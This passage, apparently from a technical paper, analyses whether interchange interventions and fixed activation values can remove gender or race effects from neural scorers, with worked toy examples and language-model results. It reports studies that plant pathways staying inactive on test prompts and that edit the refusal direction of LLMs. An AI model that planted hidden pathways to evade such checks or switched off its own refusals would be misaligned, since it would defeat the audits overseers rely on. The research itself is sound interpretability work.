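The score can be misleading when the attribute rarely changes the decision. Suppose an employer interviews everyone with S + A of at least 5.5, where S is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and half the applicants have A = 1 and the rest A = 0. Changing A alters the decision only for people with S = 5. If the researcher draws bases and sources at random, the causal model predicts a changed decision for one pair in twenty. A swap at a site that has no effect on the decision therefore scores 95%. The score is informative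 only if the test includes enough pairs for which the causal model predicts a change.

The other is the size of the effect. Suppose now that the network computes

Y = S + 0.7A + 0.3A

where the first 0.7A passes through the site and the remaining 0.3A takes a bypass route, a path from the attribute to the output that avoids the site. A researcher swaps only the site and compares the result with the causal model S + A.

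| Base | A of the source | Score in the causal model | Score in the network | Interview, in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 4, A = 0 | 1 | 5 | 4.7 | no |
| S = 5, A = 0 | 1 | 6 | 5.7 | yes |
| S = 5, A = 1 | 0 | 5 | 5.3 | no |
| S = 6, A = 1 | 0 | 6 | 6.3 | yes |

The decisions also match for every other combination, so the accuracy is 100%. But the swap changes the score by only 0.7, while the attribute's full effect is 1. If the engineer then holds the site at 0, two applicants with S = 5 score 5.0 and 5.3 depending on their group. With the cut-off at 5.5, neither gets an interview. If the employer lowers it to 5.2, only the applicant who scored 5.3 gets one, and if the employer ranks applicants by score, members of one group always rank above equally qualified people in the other.

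Measuring the change in the score or the log odds reveals the missing 30%, but it can also overstate an effect. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.505, and an intervention that lowers this to 0.5025. The log odds fall by half, but the model still gives the same answer. A researcher who reports both measures can catch either problem.

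### Interventions through normally inactive pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, object that a swap can change the output as predicted without touching the quantity that the network normally uses. Their example is a network with one input x and three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output equals x, which reaches it through h₃. The unit h₁ also holds x but is disconnected from the output. The unit h₂ is connected to the output but dormant, because it is always 0. A swap along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 does not change h₃. With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, it changes the hidden vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The variation in the disconnected unit h₁ has activated the dormant unit h₂, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what a swap of h₃ would have given.

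Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go shopping, and the text ends just before naming the person John gives milk to, which the model should complete with "Mary". They trained two directions to capture the order of the names, one in the hidden units of a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found to contribute little, and the other in the residual stream. The feed-forward layer has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on anything later.

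They then repeated each swap using only the part of the direction that can affect later components, and again using the whole vector. The table shows the proportion by which each swap reduced the log odds of the right name over the wrong one, and how often the model switched to the wrong name.

| What they swapped | Feed-forward: log odds | Feed-forward: switched | Residual stream: log odds | Residual stream: switched |
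|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole vector | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the feed-forward layer, removing the unreadable part of the direction eliminates most of the effect, and copying the entire activation has no such effect. In the residual stream, the three rows are similar. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the residual-stream direction is faithful to the model's computation and that the feed-forward direction is an illusion.

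Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as reflecting how a network really spreads information over many units. They interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since the model gets about 92% of these sentences right. They also argue that the test rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, the readable part of h₃ itself is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5.

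This last argument depends on using a vector shorter than 1. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a swap in the subspace that the readable part spans, which requires scaling the vector to length 1. The vector is then (0, 0.89, 0.45), the hidden vector becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5, so h₃ passes. But the readable part of the supposedly illusory direction lies along the same line, so it passes too, and the three-unit network can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this network, because a rotation of the hidden layer makes v play the role of h₃. Their evidence from GPT-2 doesn't rely on the toy network, and the hardest part of that evidence to explain away is the result of copying the whole feed-forward vector.

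Tanyel and Ayvaz turn that comparison into a general check. Copying the whole vector requires no training and transfers only what the network itself computed at the site. Swapping along a learned direction can still have a larger effect. Suppose the source differs from the base by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Copying the whole vector changes the output by 1. A swap along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.207, because it also moves the second coordinate, which is the same in the source and the base. The dormant pathway appears here, with two numbers instead of three, if the output is the second coordinate only. Copying the whole vector then changes nothing, but a swap along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) changes the output by 0.5.

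Learned directions often had a larger effect than the whole vector. Distributed alignment search with its usual training objective found such directions at 16,489 of 18,221 sites in the six small models. At 4,300 sites, the direction changed the output although copying the whole vector had no significant effect of the predicted kind. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the whole vector's effect instead of maximising the probability of the counterfactual answer, most of the excess disappeared. A large effect from a learned direction is therefore weak evidence unless the whole vector has a comparable one. But this check compares only the sizes of the effects, and even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated has a larger effect than its whole vector (140.7% compared with 123.6%).

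*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) separates harmless interventions, which produce unusual activations that do not affect the behaviour under study, from "pernicious" ones, which activate hidden pathways. *Parasite Features* shows that the pathway need not be hidden. Sutter, Yao and their co-authors trained an alignment on an absurd rule, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The language model Pythia-1B does not follow this rule, but an alignment only slightly more flexible than a rotation, with one extra linear map on two coordinates, made the subject's gender control the verb. It did this by joining a direction that separates the genders to an unrelated direction that the model uses for singular and plural.

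This error could lead an engineer who wants to remove bias to introduce it. Suppose that a layer holds gender g, coded as 1 or −1, and qualifications s, and that the score is s, so the network is unbiased. Swapping the component along (1, 1)/√2 between two applicants who differ only in g still changes the score, so the direction appears to carry gender. If the engineer then sets that component to 0 for every applicant, the score becomes (s − g)/2, and an applicant with s = 3 scores 1 if g = 1 and 2 if g = −1. Comparing the network's ordinary outputs on counterfactual pairs beforehand would have shown that gender had no effect on the score.

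That precaution is not enough when the network does behave as the causal model predicts. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and Sutter and colleagues found a two-dimensional site that seemed to hold the carried 1. Deleting the site lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model does not use the site, but not proof, because other parts of a model can compensate for a deletion.

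### Alignments that are too flexible

A rotation can find only attributes that the network represents linearly, as amounts along directions. Networks compute non-linear functions, so some attributes might have a more tangled representation, and a more flexible alignment could find them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction the test becomes empty: any causal model that solves the task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof covers swaps of values that occur on actual inputs, and assumes that

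- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- in every layer, some activation vector produces each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the variables of the causal model.

The result holds because, under the second and third assumptions, an unrestricted alignment can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. If every résumé produces a distinct vector, the vector identifies the résumé, and the alignment can compute from it whatever the causal model requires. Because every output has at least one vector that produces it, the alignment can then translate the result of any swap into a vector that gives the desired output.

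Sutter, Minder and their co-authors showed in experiments that such alignments can be learned. On the task with Mary and John, non-linear alignments reached 100% accuracy in Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all. Linear alignments came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. These accuracies were measured on pairs held out from training, so testing on new pairs does not by itself expose an empty alignment. The exception was one causal model in the task with four objects, the hypothesis that the network merely stores the first object, for which accuracy stayed at about 50%. They attribute this to the limited size of the alignment they trained.

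The natural reply is to allow only linear alignments. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) observes that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do have non-linear representations. The restriction therefore assumes that networks store information linearly, and a high score supports the causal model only if that assumption is true. The restriction is also an incomplete defence, since the alignments in *Parasite Features* were linear.

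Researchers who train classifiers on activations have long had the same difficulty. A sufficiently powerful classifier can learn the attribute itself instead of revealing what the network encodes, and researchers have never agreed on how powerful a classifier should be. Interchange interventions provide evidence that decoding does not, because they change the network's output, but researchers still need to limit the power of the tool they use to find the attribute.

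### What a good alignment establishes

High alignment accuracy shows that swapping the site changes the output as the causal model predicts, on inputs like those in the test. Other sites may also carry the attribute. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement between two models under corresponding interventions need not determine where each variable is represented.

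A successful alignment also doesn't show that the site holds the variable in the form the causal model describes. Geiger and colleagues found a perfect alignment in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, where the sentences differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The site seemed to represent the relation between the two words, but a second rotation split it into one part for each word's identity, so it did not store the relation itself. Similarly, a site for "gender" in a résumé screener might hold the applicant's first name, and there would be no reason to expect an alignment trained on names to carry over to colleges or hobbies.

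The engineer can find a usable site even with a wrong account of the mechanism. In the three-unit network, suppose the engineer holds the amount along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 at 0. The hidden vector becomes (0.5, −0.5, 1) for x = 1 and (2.5, −2.5, 5) for x = 5, and the output is 0 for every x. The original pathway is intact, since h₃ still carries x to the output, but h₂ now takes a value that exactly cancels h₃'s contribution. The argument that a fixed value removes an attribute's effect depends only on perfect agreement between outputs, so it holds even if the account of how the network produces them is wrong.

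## The argument that fixing a value removes the attribute's effect

Suppose an engineer has found a perfect alignment, so that every interchange intervention at the site gives the output the causal model predicts. Zur argues that the engineer can then make the network fair by overwriting the site with the same value for every input, and that any value works. The argument holds if the site takes that value on some actual input. With other values, the attribute can still have its full effect on the output.

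### Zur's argument

Zur's example is a language model that checks facts. It outputs 1 for sentences it classifies as true, but it also tends to output 1 for false sentences that sound confident, such as "The sky is surely red!" In the causal model, A represents whether a sentence is confident, another variable represents whether it is factual, and the output is 1 if the sentence is either. Zur imagines a network with three layers of 36 activations each, in which the last 12 activations of the second layer are the site for A.

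The argument has four steps:

1. The alignment is perfect. For every base and every source, swapping the site in the network gives the same output as swapping A in the causal model.
2. Fixing the site at one value removes the path from the input to the site.
3. The value of A in the input therefore no longer affects the output.
4. The network is therefore counterfactually fair with respect to A, whichever value the engineer chose.

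Zur suggests the vector (1, 2, …, 12) as an example of a fixed value. Nobody knows whether this vector represents confidence or the lack of it, but Zur reasons that this doesn't matter because the vector is the same for every sentence. This argument is about the ideal case. In Zur's experiments, the alignments were imperfect and the choice of value made a difference.

Fixing the site removes the path from the input to the site, by the definition of an intervention. But A may still affect the output through a path that avoids the site. Zur relies on the perfect alignment to rule this out, so the argument depends on how much a perfect alignment rules out.

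### The site and everything that bypasses it

Let h(x) be the value of the site on an input x, and let r(x) be everything else that the later layers receive. If the site is a direction in the residual stream at one layer and one token position, r(x) consists of the rest of that vector and the vectors at all other positions. Writing g for the later layers, the network's output is

N(x) = g(h(x), r(x))

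and after the engineer fixes the site at v, it is

g(v, r(x))

The intervention completely removes the output's dependence on h(x), but the input still affects the output through r(x). If the site were the whole layer at every position, r(x) would be empty, and every applicant would get the same score. With a smaller site, r(x) carries the applicant's qualifications but may also carry A. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* by Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) points out that the residual stream carries information from earlier layers around every component of a transformer. Whether that information includes A depends on the network.

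For a counterfactual pair x₀ and x₁, edit invariance requires that

g(v, r(x₀)) = g(v, r(x₁))

If the site is the only place that records A, then r(x₀) = r(x₁), and the equation holds for every v, so Zur's conclusion is correct even for the vector (1, 2, …, 12). But a perfect alignment does not guarantee that r(x₀) = r(x₁), because the network may hold a second copy of A that has no effect during the test.

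### Proof for realised values

A realised value is one that the site takes on some actual input. If the engineer fixes the site at a realised value, a perfect alignment guarantees edit invariance, even if r(x) contains a copy of A.

Let x₀ and x₁ be a counterfactual pair with A = 0 and A = 1, and let v = h(s), where s is an input with A = 1. Fixing the site at v and running the network on x₀ is an interchange intervention with base x₀ and source s. By the first premise, the result is the causal model's output for x₀ with A changed to 1. Since x₀ and x₁ differ only in A, this is the causal model's output for x₁. The first premise also covers the case where the base and source are the same input. That swap changes nothing, so the network and the causal model agree on every unmodified input. The result is therefore N(x₁), the network's ordinary output on x₁.

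Now run the network on x₁ with the site fixed at the same v. In the causal model, this replaces A = 1 with A = 1, so the output is again N(x₁). Therefore

g(h(s), r(x₀)) = N(x₁) = g(h(s), r(x₁))

If s has A = 0, both outputs equal N(x₀) instead. If A has more than two values, both equal the output for the version of the application with the same value of A as s.

Besides edit invariance, the proof shows that each applicant receives the score the original network would have given the same application with the source's attribute, so qualifications keep the effect they had. If the source is an application from someone named Emily, the network scores Lakisha as if her name were Emily and her qualifications were unchanged. Two sources with the same attribute produce the same scores for everyone, even if their activations at the site differ.

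Only interchanges from the source s appear in the proof, so an engineer who plans to fix the site at h(s) should test that source with many bases. The average success rate over all sources can be high even if the rate for s is low. If some interchanges from s fail, a weaker guarantee remains. The causal model predicts the same output for both members of a pair, so their outputs can differ only if at least one of the two interchanges fails. If 5% of the bases fail with this source, at most 10% of the pairs can differ. If every score is within ε of the causal model's prediction, the gap within a pair is at most 2ε.

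### A value halfway between two realised values

The guarantee does not extend to values that the site never takes. Consider a scorer that records A twice, once at the site h and once in a copy c that bypasses it:

Y = S + h + ReLU(c + tent(h) − 1)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function tent(h) rises in a straight line from 0 at h = 0 to 1 at h = 1/2, falls in a straight line to 0 at h = 1, and is 0 everywhere else. A network can compute it from three ReLU units, as 2 ReLU(h) − 4 ReLU(h − 1/2) + 2 ReLU(h − 1). The causal model is S + A.

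| h | c | tent(h) | Last term | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | S |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | S |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | S + 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | S + 1 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | S + 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | S + 3/2 |

The first four rows cover every ordinary input and every interchange intervention. The score is S + h in all of them, as the causal model predicts, so the alignment is perfect. Fixing h at 0 or at 1 removes the difference between Emily's and Lakisha's scores.

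An engineer who wants to favour neither group might fix h at the average, 1/2. With S = 3, Lakisha then scores 3.5 and Emily 4.5. The gap is 1, the same as before the intervention. If the network stored A as −1 or 1 instead, the halfway value would be 0, and setting the site to zero would also leave the gap unchanged.

The scorer passes every test because its last term is zero whenever h is 0 or 1. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) give the general principle that adding a term that is zero in every state an experiment reaches leaves the experiment's data unchanged. Running more interchanges doesn't help, since each one sets h to 0 or 1. Replacing the ReLU term with the smooth term 4ch(1 − h) also leaves the scores in the table unchanged, so the result doesn't depend on the tent's sharp corners.

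The theory of causal abstraction has a restriction that excludes this case. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues, including Zur, define the alignment so that it translates a value of the site into a value of A only if some input produces that site value, and is undefined otherwise. They mention that Beckers and Halpern had earlier required the translation to cover every value. If it did, and the two models agreed under every intervention, Zur's "any value" would follow, because fixing the site would always amount to setting A to some value in the causal model. The tent scorer does not meet this stricter requirement. At h = 1/2 its scores for two equally qualified applicants are S + 1/2 and S + 3/2, and no single value of A makes S + A equal to both. Interchange interventions alone cannot reveal this failure.

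Zur's formal statement fixes the site at a value Π(a), which corresponds to some value a of the attribute. If Π(a) has to be a realised value, the statement is true by the proof above. That proof does not necessarily apply to the vector (1, 2, …, 12), because nothing in the example ensures that any sentence produces it.

The average over a single group can also be an unrealised value. A small network in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* assigns an input to class A if its score is positive. Two members of the class have activation vectors (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and they score 0.25 and 0.5. The average of these vectors is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, so the network does not assign it to class A.

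### The controlled direct effect

The gap that remains at a chosen value v has a name in causal inference. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the controlled direct effect of one variable on another as the change in the outcome when the first variable changes and every intermediate variable stays at a chosen value. With the site as the intermediate variable, the controlled direct effect for a pair is

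D(v) = g(v, r(x₁)) − g(v, r(x₀))

The network with its site fixed at v is edit-invariant if and only if D(v) = 0 for every counterfactual pair. It isn't enough for D(v) to average zero across pairs. If the attribute adds a point for half of the applicants and subtracts one for the other half, the average effect is zero, but every score still depends on the attribute.

Pearl contrasts the controlled direct effect with the natural direct effect, for which the intermediate variable keeps the value it would have had without the change. In one of Pearl's examples, a patient takes aspirin only when receiving a certain treatment, and the treatment helps the patient only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the treatment is zero, because the patient takes no aspirin when untreated, and the treatment does nothing without aspirin. The controlled direct effect is not zero if a doctor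 gives the patient aspirin whether or not the patient receives the treatment.

Interchange interventions would reveal the problem in the aspirin case, because they test both naturally occurring levels of aspirin. Giving aspirin to the untreated patient would not produce the recovery seen with treatment, so aspirin does not carry the treatment's whole effect. In the tent scorer, however, the direct effect is zero at both natural values of h and appears only between them.

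This also affects a result in *Causal Abstraction*. Geiger and colleagues call a hidden vector a complete mediator if swapping it has the same effect on the output as changing the input, and they treat this as equivalent to having no direct arrow from the input to the output. The tent scorer without S is an exception if its input can only be 0 or 1. Swapping h has the same effect as changing the input, but with h held at 1/2 the input still changes the output through c. The equivalence needs the added condition that the hidden vector is held only at values that some input produces.

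In a linear system, as Pearl notes, the controlled direct effect is the same whatever value the intermediate variable has. Take the scorer with a bypass route from the last section,

Y = S + 0.7h + 0.3c

where h and c are again both equal to A. Fixing h at v gives S + 0.7v + 0.3A. The gap is 0.3 for every v, including the realised values 0 and 1. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the alignment is imperfect: swapping h misses the 0.3 that c carries. It does show that cutting the path through the site is not enough by itself.

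### How a cut-off can restore the attribute's effect

An ordinary cut-off can serve the same purpose as the tent, which may look contrived. Suppose that the employer interviews everyone whose score is at least 5.5 and that S is a whole number. If the researcher compares interview decisions instead of scores, every interchange in the linear scorer succeeds, as the last section showed. The proof then guarantees that fixing h at 0 or 1 gives both members of every pair the same decision, but it does not cover values in between.

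| Site fixed at | Gap in the tent scorer | Gap in the linear scorer | Linear scores for S = 5 (A = 0, A = 1) | Interview (A = 0, A = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 5.0, 5.3 | no, no |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.3 | 5.175, 5.475 | no, no |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.3 | 5.35, 5.65 | no, yes |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.3 | 5.525, 5.825 | yes, yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 5.7, 6.0 | yes, yes |

Before the intervention, applicants with S = 5 scored 5 or 6, so only those with A = 1 got an interview. With h fixed at 1/2, it is still only those with A = 1 who get one. Applicants with S of 4 or less still miss the cut-off, and those with S of 6 or more still reach it. Nobody's result has changed, even though the engineer has overwritten a site with 100% interchange accuracy.

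For this to happen, the scorer needs only a small copy of A outside the site and a cut-off that hides the copy's effect at the two realised values. It doesn't need a dormant unit or special function. Many classification networks have this form because they turn a numerical score into a decision at the end.

### When an unrealised value is safe

Three quantities limit the damage that an unrealised value can do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues study the interaction between a component and its bypass, meaning the part of their joint effect that is left over after adding up their separate effects. They prove that if the later layers are smooth, the size of the interaction is at most the product of

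- how far the component's output moves;
- how far the bypass moves;
- the greatest curvature of the later layers in between.

The same reasoning applies to a fixed value. Suppose that the alignment is perfect and h(s) is a realised value, so that D(h(s)) = 0. Moving the site from h(s) to v changes the gap only through an interaction with the bypass, and therefore

|D(v)| ≤ ‖v − h(s)‖ × ‖r(x₁) − r(x₀)‖ × K

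where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and K is the greatest curvature. The gap is zero if v is the realised value itself, if the bypass carries no trace of the attribute, or if the later layers have no curvature in this region.

Using an average is justified if the later layers are linear in the site's value, apart from a constant. D(v) then changes at a steady rate along any straight line. Since it is zero at the realised values for both groups, it is zero everywhere on the line through them, including the midpoint. In the scorer Y = S + A from the first section, for example, any constant for A works, even one that no applicant could have.

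Measuring the interaction between realised values cannot show that the later layers are linear. In the tent scorer, the interaction between h and c is 0 when h moves from 0 to 1, but 1 when h moves from 0 to 1/2. In the smooth version, with the term 4ch(1 − h), the mixed derivative in h and c is 4(1 − 2h), which is positive for h below 1/2 and negative above, so it averages to zero from 0 to 1.

Interactions are common in trained transformers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small (the parallel units that carry out its attention steps) by their effect on the output, once including the interaction and once excluding it. With no interaction, the two rankings would have a correlation of 1. The correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, but 0.603 for a test of gender bias.

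In a result they call exploratory, Kadu and colleagues found a much smaller interaction between two heads in GPT-2 small from the circuit for the task with Mary and John. Changing the earlier head's output altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. They also tested how visible an interaction would be in different experiments, using 185 runs on pairs of attention outputs in three language models. In 171 of the runs, the interaction they predicted from the connection between the two sites was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they changed both sites as when they changed one at a time. Swapping only single sites therefore gives weak evidence that the later layers are linear.

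### Hidden pathways in language models

An unrealised value is most dangerous if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added such pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' ordinary behaviour did not change. One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

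Distributed alignment search readily used the planted pathways. In the gender task, pathways of the type that pushes individual units outside their usual range supplied more than half of each swap's margin in 81–100% of the search's successful swaps.

Such pathways seem to be rare in unaltered models. In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their natural range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successful interventions on subject–verb agreement relied on such units when Liu and Chen excluded the main directions at the last token from the search. Their check is unreliable when each unit stays within its usual range and only the combination is unusual. They tested swaps and shifts of activations, not one value fixed for every input, so the figures are only indirect evidence about fixed values.

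Choosing a value close to natural ones may not avoid the problem. Liu and Chen tested whether distance from the nearest natural vector could identify swaps that had succeeded through a planted pathway. In the gender task it did worse than guessing, scoring 0.21 to 0.46 where 0.5 is chance, so these swaps tended to be closer to natural vectors than genuine swaps were. The bound on |D(v)| shrinks as this distance does, but the curvature can be large enough to make the bound useless.

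The more reliable check is to measure D(v) directly by fixing the site at v and testing for edit invariance on many counterfactual pairs. This works for any value and would have detected the failures of both the tent scorer at 1/2 and the linear scorer at every v. As with interchange accuracy, testing a sample of pairs cannot prove that the gap is zero for the rest.

### Edit invariance and counterfactual fairness

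Even with a realised value and a perfect alignment, the proof establishes only edit invariance, which Zur's last step treats as counterfactual fairness. The two are the same if the attribute affects nothing else in the input. This condition holds in the fact-checking example, where replacing "maybe" with "surely" changes how confident the sentence is but not its claim about the sky.

The proof compares two applications with the same qualifications. This restriction matters if the attribute also affects qualifications, as in the world with unequal schools. If the applicant had been born with the other value of the attribute, their qualifications would have been different, r(x) would reflect the difference, and the score could change even though the site is fixed.

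The model would also be counterfactually fair if the bypass r(x) depended only on variables that the attribute does not affect. This follows from a theorem of Kusner and colleagues and holds for any choice of v. In their insurance example, race affects the colour of the car a person drives, so an insurer that fixed only the value for race would fail this condition if it still charged according to colour.

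Edit invariance is close to a standard that courts have used. Pearl quotes a ruling from a 1996 employment case in which the test is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". "Everything else" includes the employee's qualifications, whatever caused them.

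## Which value to fix

With a perfect alignment, any realised value guarantees edit invariance. Alignments in trained networks are imperfect, however, and engineers have often fixed the site at zero or at an average. All these choices use the same edit. Let h be the activation vector at the site, P the orthogonal projection onto the subspace that carries the attribute, and I the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The edited vector is

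h′ = (I − P)h + Pv

The term (I − P)h keeps everything outside the subspace, and Pv puts the same content inside it for every applicant. (P is now the whole projection, which the formula for distributed alignment search wrote as P Pᵀ.) For a single direction u of length 1, the edit becomes

h′ = h + (b − h · u)u

where b = v · u is the target. Choosing v then means choosing one number, because the rest of v has no effect.

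### One activation, five values

Suppose that u = (0.6, 0.8) and that the average activation is (4, 2) in group 0 and (5.2, 3.6) in group 1. These averages have components of 4 and 6 along u. An applicant from group 1 has h = (6, 3), whose component along u is also 6. Fixing this value at zero subtracts 6u = (3.6, 4.8) from h and leaves (2.4, −1.8). Fixing it at 5, the midpoint between the two group averages, then adds back 5u = (3, 4) and gives (5.4, 2.2).

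| Fixed value | Target b | Edited activation | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | (2.4, −1.8) | 6 |
| Mean of group 0 | 4 | (4.8, 1.4) | 2 |
| Midpoint of the two means | 5 | (5.4, 2.2) | 1 |
| Overall mean, if 80% are in group 1 | 5.6 | (5.76, 2.68) | 0.4 |
| Mean of group 1 | 6 | (6, 3) | 0 |

Fixing the value at zero assumes that zero represents the absence of the attribute. Fixing it at one group's mean makes the network process everyone roughly as a typical member of that group, provided that the average of many activations affects the network as an individual activation would. Zur proposed the midpoint between the groups, hoping to reduce the effect of gender while preserving the model's performance. This assumes that later layers process a value between the groups as neutral, which can be false even when the alignment is perfect.

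The engineer can also find the actual application whose value is closest to the group's mean and use that value for everyone.

### Why zero is an arbitrary value

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a network's components. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that the next layer computes Wh + k, where W holds its weights and k is a constant, and that nothing else reads h. Adding a vector c to every activation and replacing k with k − Wc changes nothing, because

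W(h + c) + k − Wc = Wh + k

The two networks give the same output on every input, but setting the site to zero affects them differently. If a network stores the attribute as 4 or 6 and the next layer subtracts 5, that layer normally works with −1 or 1. Setting the site to zero makes it work with −5 instead.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) divides a component's output into its mean over a reference set of inputs and its deviation from that mean. Setting the output to zero removes both parts, while setting it to the mean removes only the deviation. The mean is the same for every applicant, so removing it does nothing to hide the attribute and may disrupt the later layers.

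Setting activations to zero or to their mean makes little difference in networks whose activations average close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the accuracy lost when the units most involved in grammatical agreement are set to each value. The correlation between the two losses was at least 0.988 in five families of models with mean activations near zero, but 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means are often far from zero. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), disabling five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on a mathematics test by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a difference within the variation between samples. Both experiments measured accuracy, not bias. When Karvonen and Marks zeroed the race and gender directions in Gemma-3 models, which have unusually large activations,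 the models could no longer give valid answers.

### The midpoint and the overall mean

The midpoint gives both groups equal weight, while the overall mean gives every person equal weight. If a share p of applicants belongs to group 1, and the group means along u are b₀ and b₁, then

overall mean − midpoint = (p − 1/2)(b₁ − b₀)

With 80% of applicants in group 1, the difference in the example is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Fixing the value at the overall mean minimises the average squared distance that the edit moves people's activations. But it moves activations further for the smaller group, typically 1.6 units for group 0 and 0.4 for group 1.

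If each unit along u adds one point to the score, fixing the value at the overall mean leaves the average score unchanged, while fixing it at the midpoint lowers the average by 0.6. With a fixed cut-off, the employer may interview fewer people if the midpoint is used. The midpoint's advantage is that it stays the same when the mix of applicants changes. In this linear case, the choice only shifts all scores by the same amount.

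### Affine concept editing

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, propose a formula that covers both group means and every value on the line through them. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. Let m₀ and m₁ be the mean activations of the groups, d = m₁ − m₀ their difference, and proj(h) the projection of h onto d. Affine concept editing computes

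h′ = h − proj(h) + proj(m₀) + αd

Marshall and colleagues derive this by measuring activations from m₀ instead of from the origin. They write h as m₀ + (h − m₀), remove the part of h − m₀ that lies along d, and add back αd for a chosen α. Setting α to 0 gives everyone group 0's mean along d, 1 gives group 1's mean, and 1/2 gives the midpoint.

A common way to steer a model is to add αd without removing proj(h). This cannot remove an attribute, because it moves both groups equally. In the example, subtracting one unit changes 4 and 6 to 3 and 5, leaving the gap at 2.

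Marshall and colleagues used the method to control whether ten language models refused requests. In RWKV v5, which is not a transformer, zeroing the direction produced nonsense, while the affine edit produced coherent text. But fixing the amount along d did not fully determine the behaviour. In Llama 3 8B, harmful and harmless prompts had nearly equal refusal rates only when α was about −0.5 or 1.5, outside the range between the two means. The researchers suggest that the direction may be flawed or that the edit may leave some of the information in place.

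Karvonen and Marks use the midpoint for race and gender, but they divide each entry of d by the standard deviation of the corresponding activation and then scale the result to length 1. This reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models' general performance. The new direction is usually not parallel to d, so fixing the amount along it can leave part of the difference between the group means.

### Values taken from other applicants

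Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, average the activations in a race subspace over a batch of applicants and give that average to everyone in the batch. The average is not strictly constant, because changing one applicant's attribute in a batch of n moves it by 1/n of the change in that applicant's activations in the subspace.

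Suppose a batch has ten applicants, and changing a name moves that applicant's value from 4 to 6. The average then rises by 0.2. If each unit adds one point to the score, the gap within the counterfactual pair shrinks from 2 to 0.2 but does not disappear. An applicant's score also depends on who else is in the batch. The average is 4.6 if three of the ten belong to group 1 and 5.4 if seven do. Using a fixed average, calculated once from a separate set of applications, solves both problems.

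A value taken from one source application and used for every applicant is constant and realised, as the proof in the last section requires. Drawing a new source at random for each applicant also makes the value independent of the applicant's own attribute, but two identical applications can then get different scores by chance.

Giving each applicant the value from their own counterfactual partner would reverse the gap rather than remove it, because Emily and Lakisha would swap scores.

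### Optimal ablation

An engineer can also search for the constant that least disturbs the network. Li and Janson (2024) developed this method in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* to measure how much a component matters to a task by disabling, or "ablating", it. They distinguish two ways in which overwriting a component can harm the output. Deletion removes information that the network needs, while spoofing inserts false information, so that the network treats one input as another or receives a combination of signals that did not occur in training.

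Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs that relies entirely on one component to distinguish them. Without the component's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of one half. If the component instead takes the value it has on the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label.

Optimal ablation fixes the component at

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(N with the component at a, N)

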